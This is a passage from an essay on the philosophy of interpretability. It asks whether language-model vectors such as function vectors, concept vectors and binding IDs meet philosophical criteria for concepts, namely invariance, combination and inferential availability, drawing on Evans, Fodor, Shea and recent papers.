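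The two rankings overlap more further down. Their top 100 heads had 28 in common, whereas two random sets of 100 from Llama 8B's 1,024 attention heads would share about 10. Some heads may therefore play both roles to some degree. But most heads had almost no causal effect, so many in the lower part of the patching list hardly matter.

Function vectors grouped the prompts by format, while concept vectors grouped them mainly by relation. Two function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors, so the concept vectors also contained some information about the format.

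Opiełka and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first was that multiple-choice prompts stood apart only because the answer was a letter. When the model had to answer with the word itself, the function vectors for these prompts still formed a separate group. The second was that patching within one format favors heads specific to that format. To test this, they patched activations from each format into corrupted prompts in each of the others, in Llama 70B. In all six combinations, the five most effective heads included at least one of the top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads.

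### What happens to "salty"

To see what the vectors do, the researchers added them to ambiguous prompts. Each prompt contained three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, then two examples of English-to-French translation, then a new word. Models usually translated the new word. The researchers tested whether adding an antonym vector at the last token would make them give an antonym instead.

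When the new word was "salty", Llama 70B assigned a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added antonym vectors from each kind of prompt.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
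| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from English prompts did best. The one from French prompts made the model produce a French antonym ("su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*). The one from multiple-choice prompts made the model open a bracket, as if to answer (a) or (b). The concept vector raised "sweet" every time.

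This is a favorable example, because the strength of the vectors and the number of heads were chosen by testing them on antonyms, and the results varied more for other relations. In general, function vectors had larger effects when the format matched but often did badly when it didn't, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

The concept vector seems to carry something like "give the opposite", and the prompt determines the language. English was the right language in all of these tests, so the vector could have meant "English antonym". Opiełka and colleagues therefore wrote prompts in which the antonyms were in Spanish. Concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, for example *muerto* (dead) for *vivo* (alive). Function vectors from Spanish prompts, by contrast, seemed to carry a general signal for a foreign language.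 When added to the original ambiguous prompts, they pushed the model toward French almost as much as vectors from French prompts did.

### Why this is awkward

On Yetman's account, a candidate vector has to play a causal role to represent something. It also has to stay the same to be used in inferences like the one about turtles. The function vector has the causal role but changes with the format. The concept vector changes much less, but patching it into a corrupted prompt does not restore the answer. It also has almost no effect when the prompt contains no examples, whereas adding a function vector for antonyms to the bare prompt "fast:" can make a model answer "slow". Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a task the prompt already suggests but not to start one.

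Neither vector is a very good candidate for the model's concept of an antonym. The "concept vector" is similar across these three formats partly because the researchers picked its heads for that similarity, so its name isn't evidence that it is the concept. The steering tests are better evidence, because the choice of heads didn't guarantee that a vector from multiple-choice prompts would make "sweet" more likely.

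Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. Concept vectors might detect the relation while function vectors carry it out, or the concept-vector heads might be a backup that contributes little in normal use. The failure of patching seems to favor the second explanation, but researchers patched only one head at a time. If several heads each carry part of the information about the relation, replacing any one of them might have little effect even though the model depends on the group. Removing the group and checking whether the function vectors become weaker would help decide between the two explanations.

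The function vector can also be defended, because low cosines across formats don't rule out a shared representation of the relation that a linear operation could read. Opiełka and colleagues argue that they do, but the vectors $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$ have a low cosine and still share their first coordinate. The cross-format patching results suggest that something like this may be happening. When the researchers patched the output of the best head on multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended prompts in English, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 0.23, so later layers must have been able to use something in that output. In the opposite direction, the gain was only 0.02, so the formats are far from interchangeable.

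The opening bracket that appeared after "salty" may then come partly from the method. The researchers added the function vector at ten times its normal strength, which can magnify side effects, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A simple test would be to train a probe to recognize relations from open-ended function vectors and then try it on multiple-choice ones.

Opiełka and colleagues (2025) had already found most of this pattern in the two Llama models. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The vectors sometimes encoded the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong, as we would expect if detecting a relation and using it are separate steps.

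The paper also reports relations with no invariant vector, such as "next". In some prompts the model had to continue a familiar list, such as Monday, Tuesday, and in others it had to name the word after a star in a jumble of words and dots. The researchers found no set of heads that represented both in the same way, which they connect to language models' trouble with letter-string puzzles. But following in the calendar and following on the page may be different relations that share an English word, and if so, there is no reason to expect a shared vector. Any test of invariance must assume which changes preserve the concept, and the choice of $T$ is easier to defend for translation than for "next".

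### One moon under several descriptions

For the France vector, the question is whether a model has the same vector for "France" and for "the country whose capital is Paris". In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. The model found the exact word 79.5% of the time with one example of the task in the prompt, and 89.5% of the time with 24. Scrambling the word order of a description made the answers worse, so the model was using more than the presence of words like "Earth" and "satellite".

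Xu and colleagues then compared the vectors from which the model predicts the word. They measured how similar each concept's vector was to every other concept's, and checked whether this pattern of similarities stayed the same when the examples in the prompt changed. The match with the pattern from 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24. They describe the result as a structure of concepts that does not depend on context.

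The relations between the vectors stay the same here, but the vectors themselves may change. Imagine a map with pins for the moon, the sun and a lamp. If we rotate the map by 90 degrees, the distances between the pins don't change, so the match with the original is perfect. But the arrow from the center to the moon points in a different direction, and a component that detects the moon by its old direction would miss it. The vectors for the moon in two prompts can therefore be quite different even with a match of 0.97, and a later layer could treat them as the same only if it could correct for the rotation.

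The vectors also come from the point where the model is about to produce a word. Two descriptions of the moon could have similar vectors only because the next token is "moon" both times. A model could have such a vector without having a representation of the moon that it uses for anything except producing the word.

### Swapping a mill for a skirt

Translation can avoid this problem because one concept leads to different words in different languages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which studies how shared representations develop as a multilingual model trains, describes a version of the test. The researchers start with prompts that ask for a translation of the word for a mill, for example from Spanish to English, and record the activation at the last token of *molino*. They repeat this for other language pairs and average the activations. Then they insert the average into a prompt that asks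 the model to translate the word for a skirt into French from a language not used in the earlier prompts.

If the model now produces the French word for a mill, the vector must have carried something about mills that the model could express in French, rather than a particular word. The prompts that supplied the vector contained no French. This is evidence about how later layers use the vector, which cosine similarity can't provide.

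*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses swaps of this kind and interprets its results as evidence that transformers represent concepts independently of language. In one experiment, the researchers took activations from prompts for translating a word from German into Italian and inserted them into prompts for translating a different word from French into Chinese. They used 200 pairs of prompts with 41 source concepts. At each layer, they measured how likely the model was to produce the source concept, and in which language. They also inserted the activations into a prompt for repeating a word, to find the layer from which the model could recover the concept. The results agreed with those of the translation experiment.

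Because the first test averages vectors across languages, success would show that the languages share a component, but not that the model normally separates it from the language-specific parts. Suppose that the vector for a mill in each language is a shared part plus a part specific to that language, and that the specific parts are of equal length and at right angles to each other. If we average the vectors from four languages, the shared part keeps its full length, while the specific parts together shrink to half the length of a single one. The average is therefore less specific to any one language than the vector the model has when it processes *molino*.

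The neuron for "Paris" in Yona and colleagues' study responded to the name in several languages, and concept vectors from English prompts produced Spanish antonyms. Sameness across languages is probably the best-supported kind of invariance in these models, at least for common words. It is also the kind that training most obviously rewards, since a model that learned every fact separately in each language would waste much of its capacity.

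### How context moves a word

Ordinary context may be a harder case than translation. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 English words into short prompts such as "Thinking of the following concept: *w*." and "Thinking of a typical situation involving *w*." If $r(w, \tau)$ is the vector for the word $w$ in the context $\tau$, and $\tau_0$ is the neutral context, then context moves the word by

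$$\phi(w, \tau) = r(w, \tau) - r(w, \tau_0).$$

Across the models, the most common direction of movement accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variation, so a later layer couldn't recover the original vectors by subtracting the same movement from every word. Words for concrete things tended to vary less in the direction they moved, and words with many close neighbors in meaning tended to move less far, though these correlations were modest, mostly between −0.2 and −0.4.

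The movements were similar in different models. Hu and colleagues took the movements of 80% of the words in one model and predicted how the remaining words moved, using only how similar the movements of different words were in another model. Their predictions were far from perfect but clearly better than predictions made with shuffled similarities. This may interest anyone who thinks, as Jerry Fodor did, that concepts have to be public, meaning that two people can have the same one.

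Hu and colleagues propose that concepts are stable because the relations among them stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each one in its own way. Their evidence for flexibility is stronger than their evidence for stability. They mostly compared different models in the same context, and two models could agree perfectly in every context even if the relations changed a lot from one context to the next. Xu and colleagues compared contexts directly, but those contexts differed only in which examples came before the description. Neither study shows that the vector for "rabbits" in a sentence about turtles is close enough to the one in a sentence about Ferraris to support an inference.

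### Do human concepts stay the same?

Perhaps none of this counts against language models, because human concepts shift with context too. In 1983, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou described categories that people put together for an occasion, such as things to sell at a garage sale. In 2015, Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan argued that people form all concepts this way. If they are right, strict invariance can't be a requirement for concepts in general, because human concepts wouldn't meet it.

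A standard reply separates a concept from the information people use with it. Nicholas Shea's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a person thinking about hunting birds with someone thinking about keeping them as pets. They draw on different information, which he calls conceptions, but may still use the same mental representation of birds. On this view, the experiments that seem to show people's concepts shifting may only show that their conceptions shift while the concepts stay the same.

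The distinction is hard to apply to a transformer because the residual stream adds everything together. By the middle layers, the vector at "birds" contains whatever identifies birds, plus anything earlier layers have retrieved about hunting or cages. Two such vectors could have a low cosine because the retrieved information differs, even if the part that identifies birds is identical. A fair test would look for a part that stays constant as the vectors change. The movements that Hu and colleagues measured are also less worrying, since a word's vector could change a lot while part of it stayed the same.

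Shea's more recent view is more permissive. According to Machery's (2026) review of Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea holds that two temporary labels in a person's working memory are the same concept if they are connected to the same lasting store of information, even if they are different kinds of label. On this view, two quite different vectors in a language model could be one concept of France if each gave access to what the model has stored about France.

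Machery has two objections. The first is that thinking about cats can lead someone to think about poetry, so we need a reason not to count poetry as part of the store for cats. The second is that formal reasoning, which Shea believes people can do, requires labels to match. In formal reasoning, the form of the thoughts determines the conclusion, as in the inference about turtles, and the process can use only the label itself, not what the label is connected to. Shea suggested in response that labels might match within one episode of reasoning but not between episodes. Machery asks why labels that can match within an episode wouldn't also match across episodes.

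For a transformer, it seems reasonable to require that a concept's vector stay the same within a prompt but, across prompts, only that the same information be accessible. Attention heads directly compare vectors within a prompt, so the vectors for the two occurrences of "rabbits" have to be alike in whatever respect those heads read. Nothing compares a vector from an English prompt with one from a separate French prompt. Training therefore rewards a match between them only indirectly, because matching vectors let the model store a fact once, which takes less capacity.

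The differences between function vectors don't disqualify them under this weaker requirement, because each prompt in the main experiment used only one format. The function vector from French prompts still led the model to words for "sweet" when the new word was "salty", so it gave access to the right antonyms in a different language. A harder test would mix formats within one prompt, giving a few antonyms in open-ended French and then a multiple-choice question in English. To answer, the model would have to carry the relation from one format to the other. If the concept vector carries it, removing that vector's heads should damage performance much more than in single-format prompts.

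## Combining with other concepts

Someone who can think that France is cold and that Peru is large can also think that France is large. Gareth Evans made this a requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), and philosophers now call it the generality constraint. In *Invertebrate Minds*, Peter Carruthers describes it for a creature with concepts of two things, $a$ and $b$, and two properties, $F$ and $G$. The creature must be able to think that $a$ is $F$, that $a$ is $G$, that $b$ is $F$ and that $b$ is $G$.

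Evans's reason was that the parts of a thought are abilities, and someone with the ability to think about John should be able to use it in more than one thought. Suppose a man could think that John was happy, but could not think anything else about John or think that anyone else was happy. We would have no grounds for dividing his thought into a part about John and a part about happiness. It could just as well be a single reaction to the sight of John smiling.

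Jerry Fodor wanted the parts to be actual items in the mind. In his 1998 book *Concepts*, he set five conditions on any theory of them, which Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, used as the basis for experiments:

1. Concepts are particular items in the mind that work as causes and effects.
2. Concepts apply to things in the world.
3. Concepts are parts of thoughts and of each other, and the whole gets its content from the contents of its parts.
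4. People learn quite a lot of their concepts.
5. Concepts are public, so two people can have literally the same one.

The first condition follows from Fodor's view that thinking is a causal process, and the second from the fact that thoughts can be true or false. The fourth is partly a concession, since he had earlier argued that most simple concepts are innate. He needed the fifth because psychology explains different people's behavior in the same terms. If two people take an umbrella because they think it will rain, the same explanation fits both only if they share the concept of rain.

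His reason for the third condition is that people can think an unlimited number of thoughts with a limited mind. Someone with concepts of 200 countries and 100 properties stores only 300 items but can think 20,000 simple thoughts. Learning about one more country adds another 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts gives this as one of the main reasons for believing in structured mental representations.

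### How much combination is enough?

Evans made an exception for combinations in which the property doesn't suit the thing in question. Philosophers call these category mistakes, such as "The number two is blue" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Category Mistakes*). Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 that he should not have made this exception. Even absurd sentences have consequences. For example, if Caesar is a prime number, then some prime number crossed the Rubicon. People also rely on such consequences to understand metaphors like Macbeth's "Life's but a walking shadow", which they could hardly do if the sentence expressed no thought.

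If Camp is right, strange combinations are a good test of whether a system combines concepts, because the system can't have learned them from experience. Golden Gate Claude's description of itself as a bridge was such a combination, but steering produced it, so it is weak evidence of what the model does on its own.

Other philosophers have argued for weaker versions of the constraint. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) raises objections to two arguments for Evans's version and offers a new argument for a weaker one. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Carruthers (2012) distinguishes several versions and argues that the well-motivated ones support the claim that insects have concepts. His best-known example is the honeybee, which can learn the direction and distance of food from another bee's dance. A bee that can represent nectar to the north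 and pollen to the east can presumably also represent pollen to the north. A weak version of the constraint requires only that each concept combine with some others, so a bee can meet it even if it never thinks about the price of pollen. In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) replies that Carruthers doesn't establish that bees meet the constraint or that we can say which concepts they have.

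People also have representations that combine in some ways but not others. Beck's *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (2012) discusses the rough sense of quantity that people share with many animals. At a glance, we can see that 10 dots are fewer than 19, and that 10 are fewer than 20, but not that 19 are fewer than 20. Someone relying on this sense alone can represent all three quantities and the relation "fewer than", but can't combine them in every way. Beck concludes that these representations are not conceptual, even though people use them in thinking as well as perceiving. The same argument would count against calling a vector in a language model a concept if it combined with some representations but not others.

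### Birds that hunt

Conjunction is the simplest kind of combination, because order doesn't matter. Under Xiong's lattice hypothesis, a concept is the region where the half-spaces for its attributes overlap, so the region for hunting birds is the overlap between the regions for birds and hunters. The word "lattice" comes from a mathematical theory in which any two concepts have a meet, the largest category that falls under both, and a join, the smallest category that covers both. The join of "eagle" and "falcon" might be "bird of prey".

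Xiong measures inclusion by degrees. Each concept $A$ has a profile, in which the number $\pi_A(m)$ measures how far its vector extends in the direction of attribute $m$. The score for the claim that every $A$ is a $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}, \qquad \phi(x) = \log(1+e^x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\phi$ gives more weight to the attributes that $B$ has most strongly. Suppose there are only two attributes, feathers and hunting, and the profiles are $(1, 0)$ for "bird" and $(0.71, 0.71)$ for "eagle". The score is then 0.67 for "every eagle is a bird" and 0.62 for "every bird is an eagle". The first score is higher, as it should be, but the gap is small.

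Xiong tested this on categories of animals, plants, food, events and cognition from WordNet, a database of English words that records relations such as a dog being a kind of canine. The vectors came from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attribute directions identified which things had which attributes with F1 scores between 70 and 83%, compared with 45 to 50% for random directions. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the right cases and few wrong ones. For inclusion, the best score was 77%, for animals in Llama 3.1 8B. The worst was 57%, for plants in Mistral 7B, where a simpler method based on averages reached 60.5%. Among Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones did much better on events and cognition but only a little better on animals, plants and food.

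The results for meets and joins are harder to interpret. Xiong tested 200 pairs of categories in each area, and the lattice method ranked the correct meets and joins higher than both comparison methods did. The joins in his examples look reasonable, such as "predator" and "canine" for "dog" and "wolf". But the meets for the same pair include "puppy" and "terrier", which are not kinds of wolf, and the meets for "horse" and "zebra" include "pony". These look more like words with similar meanings than things that belong to both categories.

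The formula may be part of the problem. It takes the lower of the two concepts' values on each attribute for a meet and the higher for a join, which seems to be the wrong way round. If "bird" is $(1, 0)$ and "hunter" is $(0, 1)$, their meet should be a hunting bird, which has both attributes and so should be $(1, 1)$. Taking the lower values instead gives $(0, 0)$, which has neither attribute.

A more basic limit is that Xiong, not the model, combined the concepts in these experiments. He fitted the attribute directions from labeled examples and then applied his formulas to the model's vectors. The results are evidence that the vectors for categories are arranged in a way that would make such combinations possible, but not evidence that the model ever forms them.

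### Taking one part away

Ablation can also test whether a network uses the parts of a combination. Lovering and Pavlick tried this with image-processing networks. Each picture showed rectangles, ovals or polygons, arranged in a row, a column or a ring, with clean or fuzzy edges. These eight simple concepts make $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ combinations. Each combination was a class with an invented name and 1,000 training images. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges.

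Lovering and Pavlick turned some of Fodor's conditions into four tests. They used five encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. Three were already trained on large collections of images, and two were trained only on the study's task. Linear classifiers then predicted the class name from the vector, and others predicted the simple concepts.

If a system's names are grounded, it should change the name to match when we replace the ovals in a picture with rectangles and leave everything else the same. The systems got about 98% of such images right. In a harder version, 99% of the training images in each class had the same color, so a system could do well by learning colors instead of shapes. On new images that broke this pattern, the pretrained encoders still scored 75%, while guessing would score about 6%.

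*Reuse.* A classifier that learns to tell rows from columns and rings using only clean ovals should also work for fuzzy polygons. Its accuracy was around 75% on combinations it hadn't seen, and higher when it was trained on most of the other combinations. One detector can thus find the same concept in different combinations, which is also evidence of the kind of sameness that the turtle inference needs.

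If concepts are modular, removing the layout from the vector for a dax should empty the layout slot and leave "oval" and "clean" intact. This mostly worked, but removing a concept that had been found from only a few classes sometimes damaged the others.

In the causality test, a system without the layout should no longer be able to tell a dax from a "slup", since the two differ only in layout. All five encoders failed. The systems still got the layout of the named class right far more often than chance.

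So the detectors could read the layout from one part of the vector, while the classifier that produced the names seems to have used something else. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares successful probes to a device that works out a word from the ripples its block letters make when thrown into a pond.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may have had a symbol for each whole class as well as symbols for its parts. If the symbol for "dax" could be active without the symbol for "oval", naming a dax would be closer to looking up a row in an 18-row table than to combining three concepts. They also looked for signs that earlier layers represent the parts and later layers build the whole from them. The layers did become able to identify the classes only after they could identify the parts. But until the final layer, mistakes about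 an image's parts mostly didn't match mistakes about its class, and the researchers considered this evidence inconclusive.

The failure may also be due to the tools available in 2022. The method for removing a concept could delete only information that a linear classifier can read, and the main results come from its first step, which removed only the most prominent direction. Suppose a network records the layout twice, in the first coordinate and again in the second. If we delete the first, a detector that relied on it will fail, but the classifier can still read the second. Deleting more directions didn't solve the problem, because it also damaged the concepts that were supposed to survive. The researchers also edited only the encoder's final output, so they could have missed a layer where the parts mattered. They suggested trying newer methods, including ROME, instead.

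Another limit is that all 18 classes were conjunctions, so a system could have passed every test without being able to represent anything in which order matters.

### Who loves whom

"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" mean different things, but if we combine the words' vectors by adding them, both sentences get the same vector. Suppose we represent "loves" by $(1,0,0)$, John by $(0,1,0)$ and Mary by $(0,0,1)$. Both sentences are then $(1,1,1)$. Using better vectors or more dimensions wouldn't help, because a sum is the same in any order.

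We can solve this problem by binding each person to a role before adding. Let the role of lover be $r_1 = (1,0)$ and the role of the one who is loved be $r_2 = (0,1)$. To keep the example small, let John be $(1,0)$ and Mary $(0,1)$. We bind a person to a role by multiplying the person's vector, as a column, by the role's vector, as a row:

$$\text{John loves Mary} = \text{John}\,r_1^\top + \text{Mary}\,r_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

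$$\text{Mary loves John} = \text{Mary}\,r_1^\top + \text{John}\,r_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two sentences now have different representations. To find out who the lover is, we multiply each sentence's matrix by $r_1$, which gives $(1,0)$, or John, for the first sentence and $(0,1)$, or Mary, for the second. Each matrix is the same kind of memory as the one for capitals, with roles as the keys and people as the values, but we build it for a single sentence rather than to store permanent facts.

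Paul Smolensky introduced this method in 1990 as tensor product binding, and it does much of what Evans and Fodor wanted. The vector for John is the same in both sentences. Any person can take any role, including one the system has never seen them in, and the meaning of the whole depends only on the parts and their roles. Overlapping role vectors cause the same interference as overlapping keys.

The disadvantage is that the vectors get large. If each person's vector has 4,000 numbers and there are ten roles, a sentence needs 40,000 numbers. A sentence that contains another, such as "Peter thinks that John loves Mary", may need ten times as many.

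Adding a tag to each person would be cheaper than multiplying. But if we put everything into one vector, the problem comes back, since

$$(\text{John} + r_1) + (\text{Mary} + r_2) = (\text{Mary} + r_1) + (\text{John} + r_2).$$

We can treat the tags and the people as vectors of the same length. Tags work if John and Mary stay in separate vectors, and a transformer can keep them separate because each token has its own residual stream.

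### How transformers keep track of what goes with what

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found evidence of such tags in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They gave models from the Pythia and LLaMA families short texts, for example that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and then asked about one of the two. The activations behaved roughly as if each one were a sum of two parts:

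$$h(\text{Alice}) \approx f(\text{Alice}) + b_1, \qquad h(\text{France}) \approx g(\text{France}) + c_1.$$

Bob and Thailand had the tags $b_2$ and $c_2$. Feng and Steinhardt called these tags binding IDs. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks up the country whose tag matches hers.

They tested this by estimating the difference between the first and second tags and using it to swap them. When they swapped the two people's tags, the models answered that Alice was in Thailand and Bob was in France. When they also swapped the two countries' tags, the models returned to their original answers. Lovering and Pavlick couldn't get this kind of causal evidence, because it requires changing which person is paired with which country without changing the people or countries themselves.

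This supports counting a France vector as a concept, because if the part for France is separate from the tag, the same part can go with Alice in one text and Bob in another. But "Alice lives in France" is an easier case than "John loves Mary". Only the person can live in the country, so a tag just has to mark that Alice and France belong together. If John and Mary only had matching tags, the model could represent that one of them loves the other, but not which one. It would also need something to mark their roles.

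*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studied how binding develops during training. It trained a transformer to give the value of one variable in short programs with lines like "a = 5", "b = a" and "c = b". The model had to follow a chain of up to four steps and ignore other chains in the same program. At first, its answers were random numbers. Then it developed a shortcut that favored assignments near the beginning of the program. Finally, it learned to follow the chains, using attention heads to move information from one token's residual stream to another's.

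This is direct evidence that a transformer can learn to bind arbitrary names to arbitrary values. It also shows that a test can mislead when the shortcut gives the right answer. But the researchers trained this model only on such programs, which reward exact binding in a way that ordinary text doesn't.

Models trained on ordinary text seem to use a less tidy method. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested nine models on texts containing many pairs, such as "Ann loves pie". Earlier work on short lists had suggested that a model answers "Who loves pie?" using the pair's position in the list, for example by looking up the person in the third pair. As lists got longer, this mechanism became less reliable for pairs in the middle. The models compensated with two other mechanisms, one that used the word "pie" to find the person bound to it and one that used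 a direct pointer to "Ann". A model of all three mechanisms matched the language models' predictions 95% of the time.

Both Evans and Fodor could accept a mixture like this, as long as Ann can be combined with any food. But a mechanism that depends on position works better for some combinations than for others, for reasons unrelated to what the words mean.

### Longer and less familiar combinations

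If models combine concepts by general rules, a longer combination should be harder only because it has more steps that can go wrong. Shani cites a 2023 study by Nouha Dziri and colleagues as evidence that transformers often rely on memorized patterns instead, and so do worse as combinations become more complex. In one task, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but its accuracy fell close to zero for longer numbers. The models also tended to do better when parts of the same calculation had appeared in their training data.

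The fall in accuracy alone is weak evidence of memorization. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, whatever the step involves, will complete 20 steps without an error 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. The link to the training data is better evidence, since a general rule should work equally well on familiar and unfamiliar numbers.

Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which helps a lot with multiplication. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested these models on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. Accuracy on every puzzle collapsed to zero beyond a certain size. Critics raised good objections to the claim about collapse, pointing out that some of the larger puzzles had no solution and that others required very long answers.

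They don't affect what is probably the study's most useful comparison. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves disks between pegs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved it with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a puzzle about getting three pairs of people across a river, which takes only 11. Length can't explain this difference. The researchers suspected that the cause was familiarity, since solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common on the internet and the river puzzle is rare at that size. The river puzzle also has more complicated rules, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation, and models have improved a great deal since then. It is still useful to vary length and familiarity separately, because they point to different problems.

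### Is a vector that can't recombine a concept?

A France vector might help a model complete "The capital of France is" but play no part when the text is about France's size, weather or neighbors. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists would deny that such a vector is a concept, because they require concepts to recombine freely. Their argument is strong. If a concept is a part of thoughts, it must be able to appear in different thoughts and contribute the same thing to each. The letters "cat" appear in "catalog" but contribute nothing about cats. A vector that works in only one kind of prompt may similarly be a fragment of a larger pattern.

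But the argument depends on Fodor's version of the requirement. Evans's constraint applies to the thinker, and a model could meet it by using one vector for France in prompts about capitals and another in prompts about weather. The model could then combine France with anything, so we could conclude only that this vector was not the concept, not that the model had no concept of France.

The usual reply to the argument is that combination comes in degrees. Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, requires a thinker to be able to form *many* of the possible combinations, and to form them when the things they are about aren't present. "Many" has no exact boundary, so her account will have borderline cases. It is less clear how the requirement about absence applies to a language model, since only text is ever present to it. People have limits too. Most of us can't follow "The rat the cat the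 dog chased bit died" at first hearing, although we have all the concepts in it. Linguists attribute such failures to limited memory, not a lack of grammar, and Millière and Buckner think the same distinction could apply to language models. They add that anyone who blames a failure on limited memory needs separate evidence for the limit.

The reply is right that we shouldn't demand every combination, but a few combinations may not be enough. Which combinations fail matters more than how many. If a model can combine France with a new property in a short text but loses track of it in a long one, limited memory is a plausible explanation. If it can combine France with wine and cheese but not with anything that texts rarely mention alongside France, the vector is probably just an association. Shani similarly points out that building explicit concepts into a model's architecture, with a separate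 unit for each, doesn't guarantee that the units combine by reusable rules.

A fair test would use invented facts, so that the model couldn't rely on stored ones. A prompt might state that Peru has banned umbrellas and Italy has banned kites, and then ask which country has banned umbrellas. The researchers would replace the part of the activation at "Peru" that represents the country with the France vector, and leave the tag unchanged. If the model answers "France", and does the same for bans on trombones and other unlikely items, the vector can combine with properties that no text has connected with France.

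## Being available to many kinds of inference

A model might combine France with a ban on umbrellas and then draw no conclusions from the result. A person who learns of the ban can conclude that tourists in Paris will get wet, that shops in Lyon will lose some business, and that at least one European country has a strange law. If the France vector only helped the model repeat which country had the ban, it would contribute very little to reasoning about France.

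Many philosophers think that a concept's part in such inferences makes it the concept it is, a view called conceptual role semantics. Robert Brandom gives the example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be as accurate as any person, but it doesn't conclude that the thing has a color or that it isn't green. Brandom therefore denies that the parrot has the concept of red, which would require knowing what counts as a reason for calling something red and what follows from doing so.

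### Which inferences does a concept need?

It is hard to say which inferences are necessary. If a concept depends on every inference a person would make with it, any difference in belief gives two people different concepts. Someone who thinks France is larger than Spain and someone who thinks it is smaller wouldn't really disagree, because they would mean different things by "France". Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this objection at length in the early 1990s.

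A theory could instead require only the inferences that hold because of meaning, such as the one from "vixen" to "female". But W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no clear way to separate these from inferences that rest on well-known facts. For example, it is hard to say whether being a country is part of the meaning of "France" or just something everyone knows about it.

People may not need to accept even basic rules of logic to have the concepts those rules involve. Modus ponens, which takes us from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q", seems as central to the concept "if" as any inference could be. In 1985, the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be a counterexample to it. Most philosophers still accept the rule, but McGee obviously knew what "if" meant. Timothy Williamson has used cases like this to argue that people can reject almost any particular inference and still have the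 concept.

We can require less of a candidate vector. It has to be available to many kinds of reasoning, but no single inference is compulsory. "Many" is as vague here as in Camp's account of combination, and the requirement can't explain what makes a vector represent France rather than Belgium. But it excludes a vector that only helps to produce the names of capitals, and researchers can test whether a vector meets it.

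### Shea's labels

Nicholas Shea accepts that "concept" can have several good definitions, and his own account explains why concepts should be so widely available. He takes a concept to be a label in working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once. The label can combine freely with other labels to make thoughts, and it gives access to many separate stores of information, some of which don't consist of beliefs. For example, someone who wonders whether a wardrobe will go up the stairs can use the concept of the wardrobe to recall how heavy it is and to imagine turning it on the landing. The answer is then a thought that the person can use in further reasoning.

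This process combines two kinds of computation. In content-specific computation, a step is reliable only because of what it is about. For example, we can go from "it's a spider" to "it has eight legs", but the same step would be wrong for ants. In content-general computation, the same step works whatever the content. If a parcel is in France or Peru, and it isn't in Peru, then it is in France, and we could replace the parcel and the countries with anything else. Shea thinks people need both. We need content-specific computation to infer how many legs a spider has, and content-general computation to work out what follows from a combination of facts we have never met before.

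In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021), Shea argued that a basic deep network performs only content-specific computation, because training gives it a large set of fixed dispositions to turn inputs into outputs. Some networks with an added memory also perform computation that is not content-specific. Large language models are harder to classify. They have no separate working memory of the kind Shea describes, and they learn mainly by predicting text, but they can solve many problems in logic. They may have learned general rules, or so many specific steps that the result looks like a general rule.

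One way to test whether reasoning is content-general is to keep the form of an argument fixed and change what it is about. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, found that models did better on logical problems when the right answer fitted what people already believe. A purely content-general process wouldn't show this effect. But people show it too, so it can't be a reason to deny content-general reasoning to models while granting it to people.

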